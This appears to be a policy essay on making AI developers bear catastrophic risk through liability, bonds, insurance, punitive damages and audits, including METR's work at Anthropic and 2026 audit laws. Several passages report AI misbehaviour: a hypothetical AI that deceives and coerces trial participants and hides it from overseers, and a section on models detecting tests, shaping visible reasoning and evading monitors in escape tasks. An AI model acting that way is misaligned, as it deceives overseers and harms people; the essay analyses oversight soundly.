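MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that Shavell treats precautions as effort rather than money. If a company pays for precautions out of the same assets that victims could claim, each dollar it spends on safety leaves it one dollar less to lose in court, and the comparison between the two rules can reverse. Paying for precautions this way makes little difference in the release example because accidents are so rare. It lowers the $2 billion threshold and raises the $3 billion one, each by about $20 million.

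Judgment-proof companies also do too much of a risky activity. A developer with $1 billion would go ahead with the minor release, which earns only $70 million. It would take no precautions and expect to lose $20 million, so its expected profit would be $50 million, even though the release causes $200 million of expected harm.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered which AI developers a $20 billion judgment would bankrupt. He thought bankruptcy extremely unlikely for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and plausible for startups such as Mistral and Cohere. He found OpenAI and Anthropic harder to predict, because their investors might put in more money after a disaster or might flee. Both companies have since raised money at far higher valuations, but a valuation isn't cash and could collapse after an accident.

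Trout concludes that inability to pay is not the main reason AI companies take too little care. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. He may well be right about the largest companies for harms the size of the one in the release example, since these companies have far more than $5 billion to lose. But even a company with $300 billion could pay for only 30% of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

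### Moving the risk into a subsidiary

A rich developer can also make itself judgment-proof. Suppose a developer with $50 billion sets up a subsidiary with $1 billion to release its model. Company law normally limits the parent's loss to what it invested, so only $1 billion is at stake and the subsidiary takes no precautions. Courts can make the parent pay (known as "piercing the corporate veil"), but they rarely do unless the parent has abused the arrangement. A company can also shield its assets by borrowing heavily against them, because secured lenders collect before accident victims in a bankruptcy.

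Pat Akey and Ian Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, found that companies respond to this kind of protection. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled that a parent company does not have to clean up a subsidiary's pollution merely because it controls the subsidiary. Some lower courts had held parents liable more readily than others, so the ruling changed the law for only some subsidiaries. Akey and Appel compared those subsidiaries with the rest, before and after the ruling, and found that the extra protection raised toxic emissions by 5% to 9%. The increase seems to have come from less investment in pollution controls, not from more production.

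That effect is modest, but the plants still had to obey environmental regulations. A subsidiary that releases AI models has fewer rules to obey, so it might respond more strongly. Shavell suggests extending liability to parent companies and others who can control what the injurer does. An AI statute could do this in advance, so that victims would not have to persuade a court to pierce the corporate veil.

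### Asset requirements and bonds

A government could let only companies with enough assets release risky models. In the release example, a $5 billion minimum would ensure thorough precautions under strict liability. But it would also exclude a developer with $1 billion in assets, even though that developer could easily afford the $90 million that a careful release costs society.

Shavell (2005) shows in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that the best minimum for a company's assets is always lower than the harm it could cause. A company whose assets fall just short of the harm already has almost the right incentives, so excluding it prevents very little harm and may stop a worthwhile activity.

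A minimum also doesn't help much if the money is gone by the time victims sue. A bond solves this by setting the money aside. The company can place government securities in an account it can't withdraw from, or pay a bank or a specialist firm to guarantee the debt. The Code of Federal Regulations lets nuclear operators use any of these methods to guarantee some of what they would owe after an accident.

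But locking up money is expensive. Suppose the developer must set aside $5 billion for a year, and could have earned five percentage points more by investing it in its own business. The bond then costs it $250 million. Thorough precautions cost another $50 million, and a 0.4% chance of losing the bond adds an expected loss of $20 million. The total is $320 million, so the developer would expect to lose $20 million on a release that earns $300 million. It would cancel the release even though it is good for society, unless the same bond could cover several releases.

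Bonds have worked in at least one industry. Judson Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied Texas oil and gas companies, many of them small enough to go bankrupt and leave a polluted well behind. After the state required them to post bonds or similar guarantees, the small companies' environmental record improved substantially and their production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records.

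### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can put more money at stake than a company has, but a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it. A developer with $1 billion that takes no precautions expects to lose $20 million. Thorough precautions and a fairly priced $10 billion policy would cost it $90 million, including a $40 million premium. Nine-tenths of that premium would cover losses that the developer could otherwise leave to its victims. The law therefore has to make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers.

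Whether compulsory insurance makes the developer more careful depends on what the insurer can observe. The table shows the cost of precautions plus a fairly priced premium for a policy covering the whole $10 billion.

| Precautions | If the insurer can check them | If the insurer can't check them |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $200 million |
| Standard | $120 million | $220 million |
| Thorough | $90 million | $250 million |
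| **Cheapest choice** | Thorough | None |

An insurer that can check precautions charges a thorough developer $40 million and a careless one $200 million. Even a developer with few assets then chooses to be thorough. If the insurer can't check, it has to charge both the same premium. Precautions then save the developer nothing, so the developer takes none. The insurer expects this and charges $200 million.

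Economists call this effect moral hazard, and it can make compulsory insurance worse than no insurance. Under strict liability, an uninsured developer with $6 billion would take thorough precautions. If it has to buy a policy from an insurer that can't check its precautions, expected harm rises from $40 million to $200 million. According to Shavell, the Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently because of this worry. Even a badly informed insurer does some good, though, because the developer would drop the minor release rather than pay a $200 million premium for it.

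Insurers usually limit moral hazard by making the customer pay the first part of any loss. In the release example, the developer would take thorough precautions only if that part exceeded $5 billion, so this method works only for developers that can pay that much.

In his 2005 paper, Shavell compares insurance requirements with asset requirements. The best insurance requirement does better than the best asset requirement if insurers can observe precautions, but either could be better if they can't.

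### When insurers make companies safer

In his paper, Trout asks when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. He has a stake in the answer because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI products. But he takes the failures of insurance seriously and rejects some forms of compulsory cover.

He finds that insurers have the most potential to prevent rare, large accidents that hurt strangers, because customers and competition do the least to prevent them. Whether insurers do so depends partly on the size of the policy. People in the industry told him that policies above roughly $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. An insurer can enter a market for small risks cheaply and learn from the claims, but it can't afford to learn about catastrophic risks that way.

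Specializing also helps an insurer prevent accidents. American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that writes liability cover for American reactors, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts its premiums to what it finds. Mutual insurers, which their customers own, tend to do better still, because the customers keep the savings from preventing accidents. Competition between insurers can be a disadvantage, because an insurer that spends money making a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival with a lower premium.

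Insurance fails worst when avoiding blame costs less than preventing harm. Trout cites research showing that some cyber insurers hired lawyers who helped hide damaging information after a breach. He therefore prefers strict liability, which leaves lawyers less to argue about. Under a negligence rule, an insurer that covers a whole industry may prefer low safety standards, because a new safeguard could raise the level of care that courts expect from all its customers.

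Leaking fuel tanks provide some of the best evidence that insurance can reduce harm. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Haitao Yin, Alex Pfaff and Howard Kunreuther, 2011) explains why other approaches to underground tanks failed. Fines did not deter small owners who could go bankrupt, and regulators had too few inspectors to enforce safety rules at every site.

Yin and Kunreuther measured the effect of insurance in a companion study with Matthew White, *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011). In the 1990s, Michigan closed a state fund that had paid for cleanups, and tank owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for riskier tanks. The researchers followed individual sites over 14 years and used neighboring states for comparison. The change reduced leaks by more than 20%, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years, and saved more than $400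 million in cleanup costs and environmental harm.

This shows that risk-based premiums do better than a fund that charges everyone alike, but it doesn't show that insurance does better than no insurance. Fuel tanks are also unusually easy to insure. An insurer can find out how old a tank is and whether it has a double wall, and records of thousands of past leaks show how much these features affect the risk. Nobody has comparable records for AI models. Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to price the risk of a particular developer's technology. Insurers could still refuse to cover developers that lack specific safeguards, as cyber insurers do with customers that don't use multi-factor authentication.

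### What AI insurance covers

According to Trout, three common kinds of insurance might cover harm caused by AI. Technology errors and omissions insurance might apply if a negligently built agent gives a customer wrong information or writes faulty code. General liability insurance might apply if AI inside a physical product injures someone, and some cyber policies might apply if an agent creates a security hole.

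Few of these policies mention AI. An insurer could argue that it never meant to cover AI, although courts tend to interpret ambiguous wording in the customer's favor. When Trout wrote in late 2025, brokers generally expected existing policies to pay for most of the kinds of AI failure seen by then, such as chatbots inventing facts.

But insurers were already adding exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, prepared optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, available from January 2026. An insurer that uses them can still sell AI cover separately, at a price that reflects the risk.

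Catastrophes are mostly uninsured. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and critical infrastructure failures, and they also cap the payout on each claim. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. In the release example, $300 million would pay for 3% of the harm.

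Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a developer could buy a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects that nobody would sell cover beyond $500 million. At 6%, a $10 billion policy would cost $600 million, twice what the release earns and 15 times the fair premium for a thorough developer. That premium would stop the release, and it would encourage precautions only if the insurer offered a discount for them.

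Trout proposes making a few frontier developers buy at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, with none of the usual exclusions. In the release example, this could bring a developer with $3 billion of its own up to the $5 billion it needs at stake, if the policy pays on top of the developer's assets and the insurer sets premiums that accurately reflect the developer's precautions. Trout would also bar developers from using a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would do little to question the parent's judgment. If ordinary insurers refused to sell the cover, developers could form a mutual insurer, or the state could force insurers to offer it jointly.

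### The nuclear bargain

The United States has had a similar system for nuclear power since 1957. The Price-Anderson Act limits what reactor operators owe the public after an accident and makes them arrange to pay up to that limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025) explains the current arrangements.

Each US nuclear reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance, for which the average site paid about $1.5 million in 2025. If an accident costs more, the operators of all 95 participating reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in all. With the private insurance and a possible 5% surcharge on the operators' share, the total comes to more than $16 billion. Congress decides whether to provide anything beyond that. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the operators'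 shared coverage as a form of self-insurance by the industry.

Collecting the full $158 million could take seven years, because the Code of Federal Regulations limits what an operator pays for an accident to $24.7 million per reactor each year. The Code still listed these amounts in August 2026.

The scheme has worked well as compensation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't use, and some did. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million then available.

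Sharing the cost does much less to make the operator at fault careful. If a nuclear accident cost $10 billion, that operator would owe only $100 million of the shared layer for its reactor, the same as for every other reactor. Suppose five AI developers had a similar scheme with no upper limit on their shares. After an accident in the release example, insurance would pay the first $500 million and each developer would owe $1.9 billion, just below the $2 billion at which standard precautions become worthwhile. Even if the premium for the first $500 million fully reflected a developer's precautions, the developer would choose only standard ones. The other four would have a strong reason to watch it, since they would be paying for its mistakes, but they would need access to a rival's safety work to do so.

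Price-Anderson's value as a model for AI is disputed. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) suggests that, because mandatory safety certification faces political obstacles, the government could offer developers a liability cap like Price-Anderson's in return for adopting rigorous safety standards and documenting their work. The paper acknowledges that a cap does nothing to limit the harm itself.

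In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil rejects the nuclear liability model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so the public can reasonably relieve operators of some of the risk, but that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. He therefore wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

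Weil has the better argument when the developer is large, because a cap weakens the incentives only of a developer that could have paid more. A $16 billion cap would not change the incentives of a company with $5 billion, so the state would give up very little in return for better safety practices. The same cap would remove most of what a company with $300 billion had at stake, and the standards would have to be very good to make up for that.

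### Punitive damages for near misses

Some catastrophes would be too large for any insurer to cover. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than $20 billion of insurance, and that American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of spare capital. A $1 trillion catastrophe would use up nearly all of it.

Weil proposes charging developers for these risks through lawsuits over smaller accidents. When an accident suggests that something far worse could easily have happened, the court would add punitive damages on top of compensation for the victims' losses.

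His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them into joining and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 of them, at a cost of $100,000 each, or $10 million in total. A court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. The court divides the $2 billion among the 100 victims, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages.

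This rightly makes the developer pay while it still can, but the $2 billion covers the whole risk only if every deployment this dangerous leads to such a lawsuit. If one in twenty does, the developer expects to pay $100 million for a $2 billion risk. To give the right incentive, the award has to equal the expected catastrophic harm divided by the chance of a near miss that leads to an award.

Suppose a release carries $100 million of expected catastrophic harm, and courts want the developer's expected damages to equal that amount. If 5% of such releases lead to a near miss, the award in each near-miss case must be $2 billion, which several AI companies could pay. If only 0.5% do, the award must be $20 billion, and the developer may again be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay in full. A developer with $5 billion would expect to pay only $25 million, a quarter of the harm it risks.

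Current law also limits punitive damages. American courts normally award them only for malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks victims could seldom prove in AI cases. In 2003 the Supreme Court also indicated that awards far above nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, but Weil's example needs 200 times, or $2 billion. Nine times would be $90 million, less than 5% of that.

Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness for punitive damages. Neither can override a constitutional limit, though courts might be more lenient toward a penalty set by statute.

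A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. If it chose 2% instead of 0.2%, the award would be $20 billion. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on a similar estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. That is fair, but a jury's mistake could bankrupt a company, whereas regulators can correct a bad estimate as they learn more.

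Weil would make developers pay sooner by requiring them to carry insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a model unless it found an insurer willing to cover it or investors willing to put up enough capital. This would give someone more cautious a say in the decision before any harm occurred. But some states, including California, don't allow companies to insure against punitive damages, so those states would also have to change that rule.

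Weil also names two conditions under which his proposal would fail. If developers and insurers are confident that near misses won't happen, punitive damages won't deter them. This could be true of the most dangerous systems, since an AI that hides its aims until it can do serious harm would cause no earlier accident to sue over. Developers may also find precautions that prevent small accidents without preventing catastrophes. In the release with $100 million of expected catastrophic harm, a safeguard that cut the chance of a near miss from 5% to 2.5% would save the developer $50 million in expected punitive damages, even if the catastrophe stayed as likely. Weil sees no strong reason to expect either problem but offers little evidence against them.

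Liability cannot address some other harms, however large the award. A court in one country may be unable to collect from a developer in another. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese developers catch up, which led OpenAI to rush out something dangerous, the victims could not sue Meta for contributing to the harm. Weil thinks this may justify regulating open-weight models directly.

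## Audits: checking precautions before harm happens

In the release example, about 98 in 100 developers that skip every precaution never have an accident, so no court looks at what they did. If an outside auditor examines the release and finds that precautions are missing, the company can face a penalty before anyone attacks the hospital. That penalty can be far smaller than the $10 billion an accident would cost, so it can influence a company that could never pay for the accident.

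### The steps of an audit

An audit needs a standard for what the company should have done. Suppose a law requires thorough precautions before a release like the one in the example, including testing the model's hacking skills and monitoring accounts for misuse.

The auditor then needs more access than an ordinary customer has. With a customer account, it can try to misuse the model, but it can't tell whether the developer ever ran the tests. To find out, it has to read internal records and interview the engineers. It may also need a version of the model without safeguards, because a model that refuses a hacking request may still be capable of hacking.

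With that access, the auditor runs its own tests and reads the company's documents. It compares this evidence with the standard and reports a finding, such as that the developer monitors accounts but never finished the hacking tests. The finding must then have consequences. A regulator might fine the company or block the release, customers might leave, or the hospital's lawyers might use the report in court after an attack.

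People use "audit" for two different jobs. In an audit of procedures, the auditor checks how the company works, including who can delay a release, whether staff ran the required tests, and what happened when a test went badly. In a test of a model, the evaluator tries to find out what the model can do and whether its safeguards work.

An audit of procedures and a test of the model can each miss what the other would catch. A developer may follow all its procedures and still release a dangerous model because the procedures were poor. A dangerous model may also pass every test because the evaluator didn't think of a trick that a criminal later discovers. Test results go out of date when the developer updates the model, while a finding about procedures may hold for longer. A test just before release also comes too late to prevent anything that went wrong while the developer was using the model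 internally.

### When cheating costs more than it saves

A company that cares only about money will comply if

*d* × *F* ≥ *S*

where *d* is the probability that the auditor detects a violation, *F* is the penalty and *S* is what the company saves by cheating. In the release example, skipping thorough precautions altogether saves $50 million. Stopping at standard precautions saves $30 million.

| Chance of detection | Fine needed to deter taking no precautions | Fine needed to deter stopping at standard |
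|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100 million | $60 million |
| 20% | $250 million | $150 million |
| 5% | $1 billion | $600 million |

The chance of detection depends on how often audits happen and how good they are. A perfect auditor that examines one release in five detects 20% of violations, and so does an auditor that examines every release but notices only one violation in five.

These fines are small compared with the harm. Under strict liability alone, a developer with $1 billion takes no precautions. But it could pay a $250 million fine, so an audit with a 20% chance of detection would make it take thorough precautions. At a 5% chance, the fine would have to be the full $1 billion, and at any lower chance, the developer couldn't pay a large enough fine.

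The penalty has to exceed the cost of taking the missing precautions. If the regulator only orders a developer to take them, a developer that waits to be caught has a 20% chance of spending $50 million, which is cheaper than spending it for certain. Permanently blocking the release is a much stronger threat. The developer then earns $250 million if it takes the precautions, $300 million if it cheats successfully, and nothing if it is caught, so it complies once the chance of detection exceeds one in six.

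Auditors also sometimes wrongly fail developers that took thorough precautions. If this happens to 5% of those developers, then with a 20% detection rate, complying lowers the chance of a fine from 20% to 5% instead of removing it. The fine has to rise from $250 million to $333 million to give the same incentive to comply. A thorough developer would then pay an average of about $17 million for violations it didn't commit, which makes very large fines a poor substitute for accurate audits.

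### Auditors who depend on their clients

We have assumed so far that the auditor reports whatever it finds. In most industries, though, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, so an honest auditor may lose the client.

The compliance condition applies to the auditor too. Suppose an audit firm earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for another five years. Failing the developer could cost the firm $10 million. If a regulator re-checks one audit in five, the penalty for lying has to be at least $50 million to deter the firm, which is probably more than a small firm is worth. Having someone other than the developer choose and pay the auditor is an easier way to remove the temptation.

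*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution and reports to the state regulator. The regulator could decertify dishonest auditors, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants reported paying about $480 for an audit that would cost roughly $800 to do properly at a typical textile plant, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

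The researchers randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible plants around the state's two largest cities for a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat $900 from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones.

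They also had the colleges re-measure pollution at some of the remaining plants, which showed how bad the old system was. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for soot and dust, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. For nearly three-quarters of the plants, auditors had reported readings just under the limit, where a reading looks legal without looking too good. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

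Auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass under the new system. Better auditors joining the system can't fully explain this, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once were more willing to report violations under the new one.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. Part of that gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and the gap shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The reduction was mostly in water pollution.

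Better detection changed behavior where a serious penalty was likely to follow. Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, and the share within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, though the pollution auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might start colluding with the auditors.

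The result is strong evidence that the usual way of hiring auditors can fail badly and that a regulator can fix it. It is harder to apply to AI, because Gujarat's auditors measured something with a legal limit, and a college could repeat the measurement a few days later. A second evaluator could repeat a test of a model's hacking skills, but no law sets a limit on those skills. Few organizations can audit a frontier developer, and they need weeks to learn how it works. For cases like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

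### METR's work at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has so far come closest to a deep audit of a frontier developer. It spent part of 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix problems.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and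 October 2025. METR was quite uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that this information was confidential and could help other developers go faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning.

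METR's access did reveal something the public would not otherwise have learned. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the version METR read. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of slightly less than two times and wrote that the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

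In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. No law required Anthropic to act on METR's finding.

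In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions. So METR is evidently willing to publish findings that its host won't like, unlike most of the auditors under Gujarat's old system.

The critic SE Gyges (2026) still argues, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR can't act as a real check because it is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges points out that accountants' independence rules would probably disqualify some METR staff.

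The point about authority is the most serious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold the company's equity or depend on it financially or operationally. METR avoids the financial conflict by refusing payment, but it can't study Anthropic from the inside without Anthropic's permission. Any evaluator in that position has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if METR has resisted that incentive so far.

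Deep access also creates a security risk. An evaluator that holds a developer's secrets is worth attacking, and an auditor that works for several developers would hold the secrets of all of them. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public AI models in March and tried but failed to reach its internal data in May. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

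### Models that are harder to test

An AI model, unlike the smoke from a chemical plant, can sometimes tell that it is being tested. It can also behave well in training while keeping other tendencies. In either case, the evaluator may see better behavior than users will.

Evaluators have partly coped by reading the model's written reasoning, which can reveal that it is planning to cheat, but this is becoming less reliable. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told recent models to escape from weak simulated test environments, the models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

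In the release example, this would lower the auditor's chance of noticing that safeguards don't work. If that chance fell from 20% to 5%, the fine needed to deter a developer from skipping precautions would rise from $250 million to $1 billion. An auditor can partly compensate by relying more on procedures, since staff records and interviews don't depend on how the model behaves. But a developer can also mislead an auditor. After a pilot review in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game them.

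### What an audit can certify without an agreed standard

Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on tests of good behavior, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. Developers also don't make standardized safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute.

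An auditor can still do useful work without a settled standard. It can certify that a company did what its own policy promised, or that its published test results match its internal records. It can also judge whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions, as METR did in May. But nobody can yet certify a frontier model as safe the way an engineer certifies a bridge, and an audit report that implies otherwise could do harm if it makes customers or regulators less careful.

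A company can pass an audit against its own policy even if that policy is weak. In the release example, a developer that promises only standard precautions would pass while leaving outsiders with $100 million of expected harm. It might even promise less to pass more easily. Cotra's argument is a good reason to publish more of the evidence, since other researchers can't work out what the standard should be if they see only the auditor's verdict. Redactions like Anthropic's may be justified commercially, but they slow that work.

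### Audit law and proposals in December 2026

The table compares the main laws and proposals. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European code mostly apply to the largest developers.

| Law or proposal | Status | Who checks the developer | Access | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Mostly the developer itself, which must disclose whether outsiders took part | No required access for outsiders | The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
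| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Mostly the developer itself, with a new state office overseeing its disclosures | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| EU code of practice | A voluntary way to comply with the binding AI Act | Outside evaluators as well as the developer, with some exceptions | The model, including a version with few safeguards | The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher, for breaching the Act |
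| White House accord | Nonbinding | Outside auditors or evaluators that partner with the company | Whatever the company grants | No legal penalty |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Not introduced | Independent evaluators | Routine reviews of models | The government could block some releases |
| California's AB 1 | Introduced on December 7, 2026 | Evaluators assigned by the state | A place inside the company | The state could issue emergency orders |

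SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. An earlier version would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement before passing the bill. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

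The compliance condition shows how weak the American penalties are. A $1 million fine can't deter a developer from saving $50 million, even if the state is certain to catch it, unless a court finds at least 50 separate violations. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue could face a European fine of $600 million, which would deter the same saving if the chance of detection were just over 8%. But the European code lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find a suitable evaluator. The developer also normally chooses the evaluator, as plants did under Gujarat's old system.

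The White House accord of September 2026, which President Trump called "morally binding", includes a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic cited the pledge when it announced METR's employee-like access. Another developer could sign the same accord and give its evaluators much less access without legal consequences.

Anthropic has also drafted a bill for Congress. According to *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026), it would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators review the models routinely. The government could block a release that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, but only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control. In October, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic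 to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would not need a license and that the government would have to prove the imminent risk in court.

The accident in the release example would easily cause more than $1 billion in damage. But a developer that took no precautions could argue that a 2% chance is not "imminent," and it might well win. The power to block a release would then be useful mainly when a disaster was already likely, although it is meant to work earlier than that.

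California's AB 1 comes closest to Gujarat's new system. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes how the state would assign evaluators to work inside developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research. Developers couldn't choose a lenient evaluator or dismiss a critical one. Developers would also have to assess catastrophic risks before using a frontier model internally, not only before releasing it.

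AB 1 would also give regulators more information between audits. Bauer-Kahan's office notes it is unclear whether SB 53 required developers to report any of the past year's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. AB 1 would require developers to report such incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were in imminent danger. The state's emergency services office could order a developer to contain an incident or disclose information about it.

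In *RTFB*, a commentary on the text of AB 1, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorses the bill but expects lawmakers to fix some technical problems first. The state would still need to find enough skilled evaluators with no ties to the companies. It would also have to decide what an evaluator should do when a developer has broken no rule but its evidence is weak, which is roughly the situation METR faced in May.

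Federal law could override some of this. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would block state laws on AI model development for three years. Senators have been negotiating a separate bill that would let the government stop unsafe releases, subject to challenge in federal court. The main dispute is over who runs the safety tests, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Senator Amy Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, also plan to require independent testing of advanced systems, according to Reuters reporting in EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

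### Licensed private regulators

If governments lack the staff to audit AI companies, they could license private firms to regulate those companies. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Clark later co-founded Anthropic, and Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist.

In their scheme, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators that show they can achieve them. Every AI company must hire one of these regulators and obey its rules. The regulators compete for clients by finding cheaper or less disruptive ways to meet the government's targets. The government checks their results and can take away a license.

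This goes further than an ordinary audit because the private firm also designs the detailed rules. Clark and Hadfield argue that private regulators could keep up with the technology better than a legislature, and could invest in new methods of oversight because they would profit from them. A firm might also hold licenses in several countries, so developers would not have to follow different rules in each.

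Under this scheme, companies choose and pay their regulators, which revives the conflict of interest that Gujarat's new system removed. Clark and Hadfield recognize the danger that companies will race to choose the most lenient regulator, and they rely on the government to prevent this by monitoring outcomes. That could work for self-driving cars, which cover enough miles for a high accident rate to show up quickly, but it would work much less well for rare disasters.

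Suppose two private regulators each oversee 50 releases like the one in the example. The strict regulator makes every developer take thorough precautions, and the lenient one lets every developer skip them. The lenient regulator still has a 36% chance of seeing no accident, while the strict one has an 18% chance of seeing at least one. A government that judged them by their records could easily revoke the wrong license. It would have to re-check some of their work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, which would require some of the expertise it was hoping to buy.

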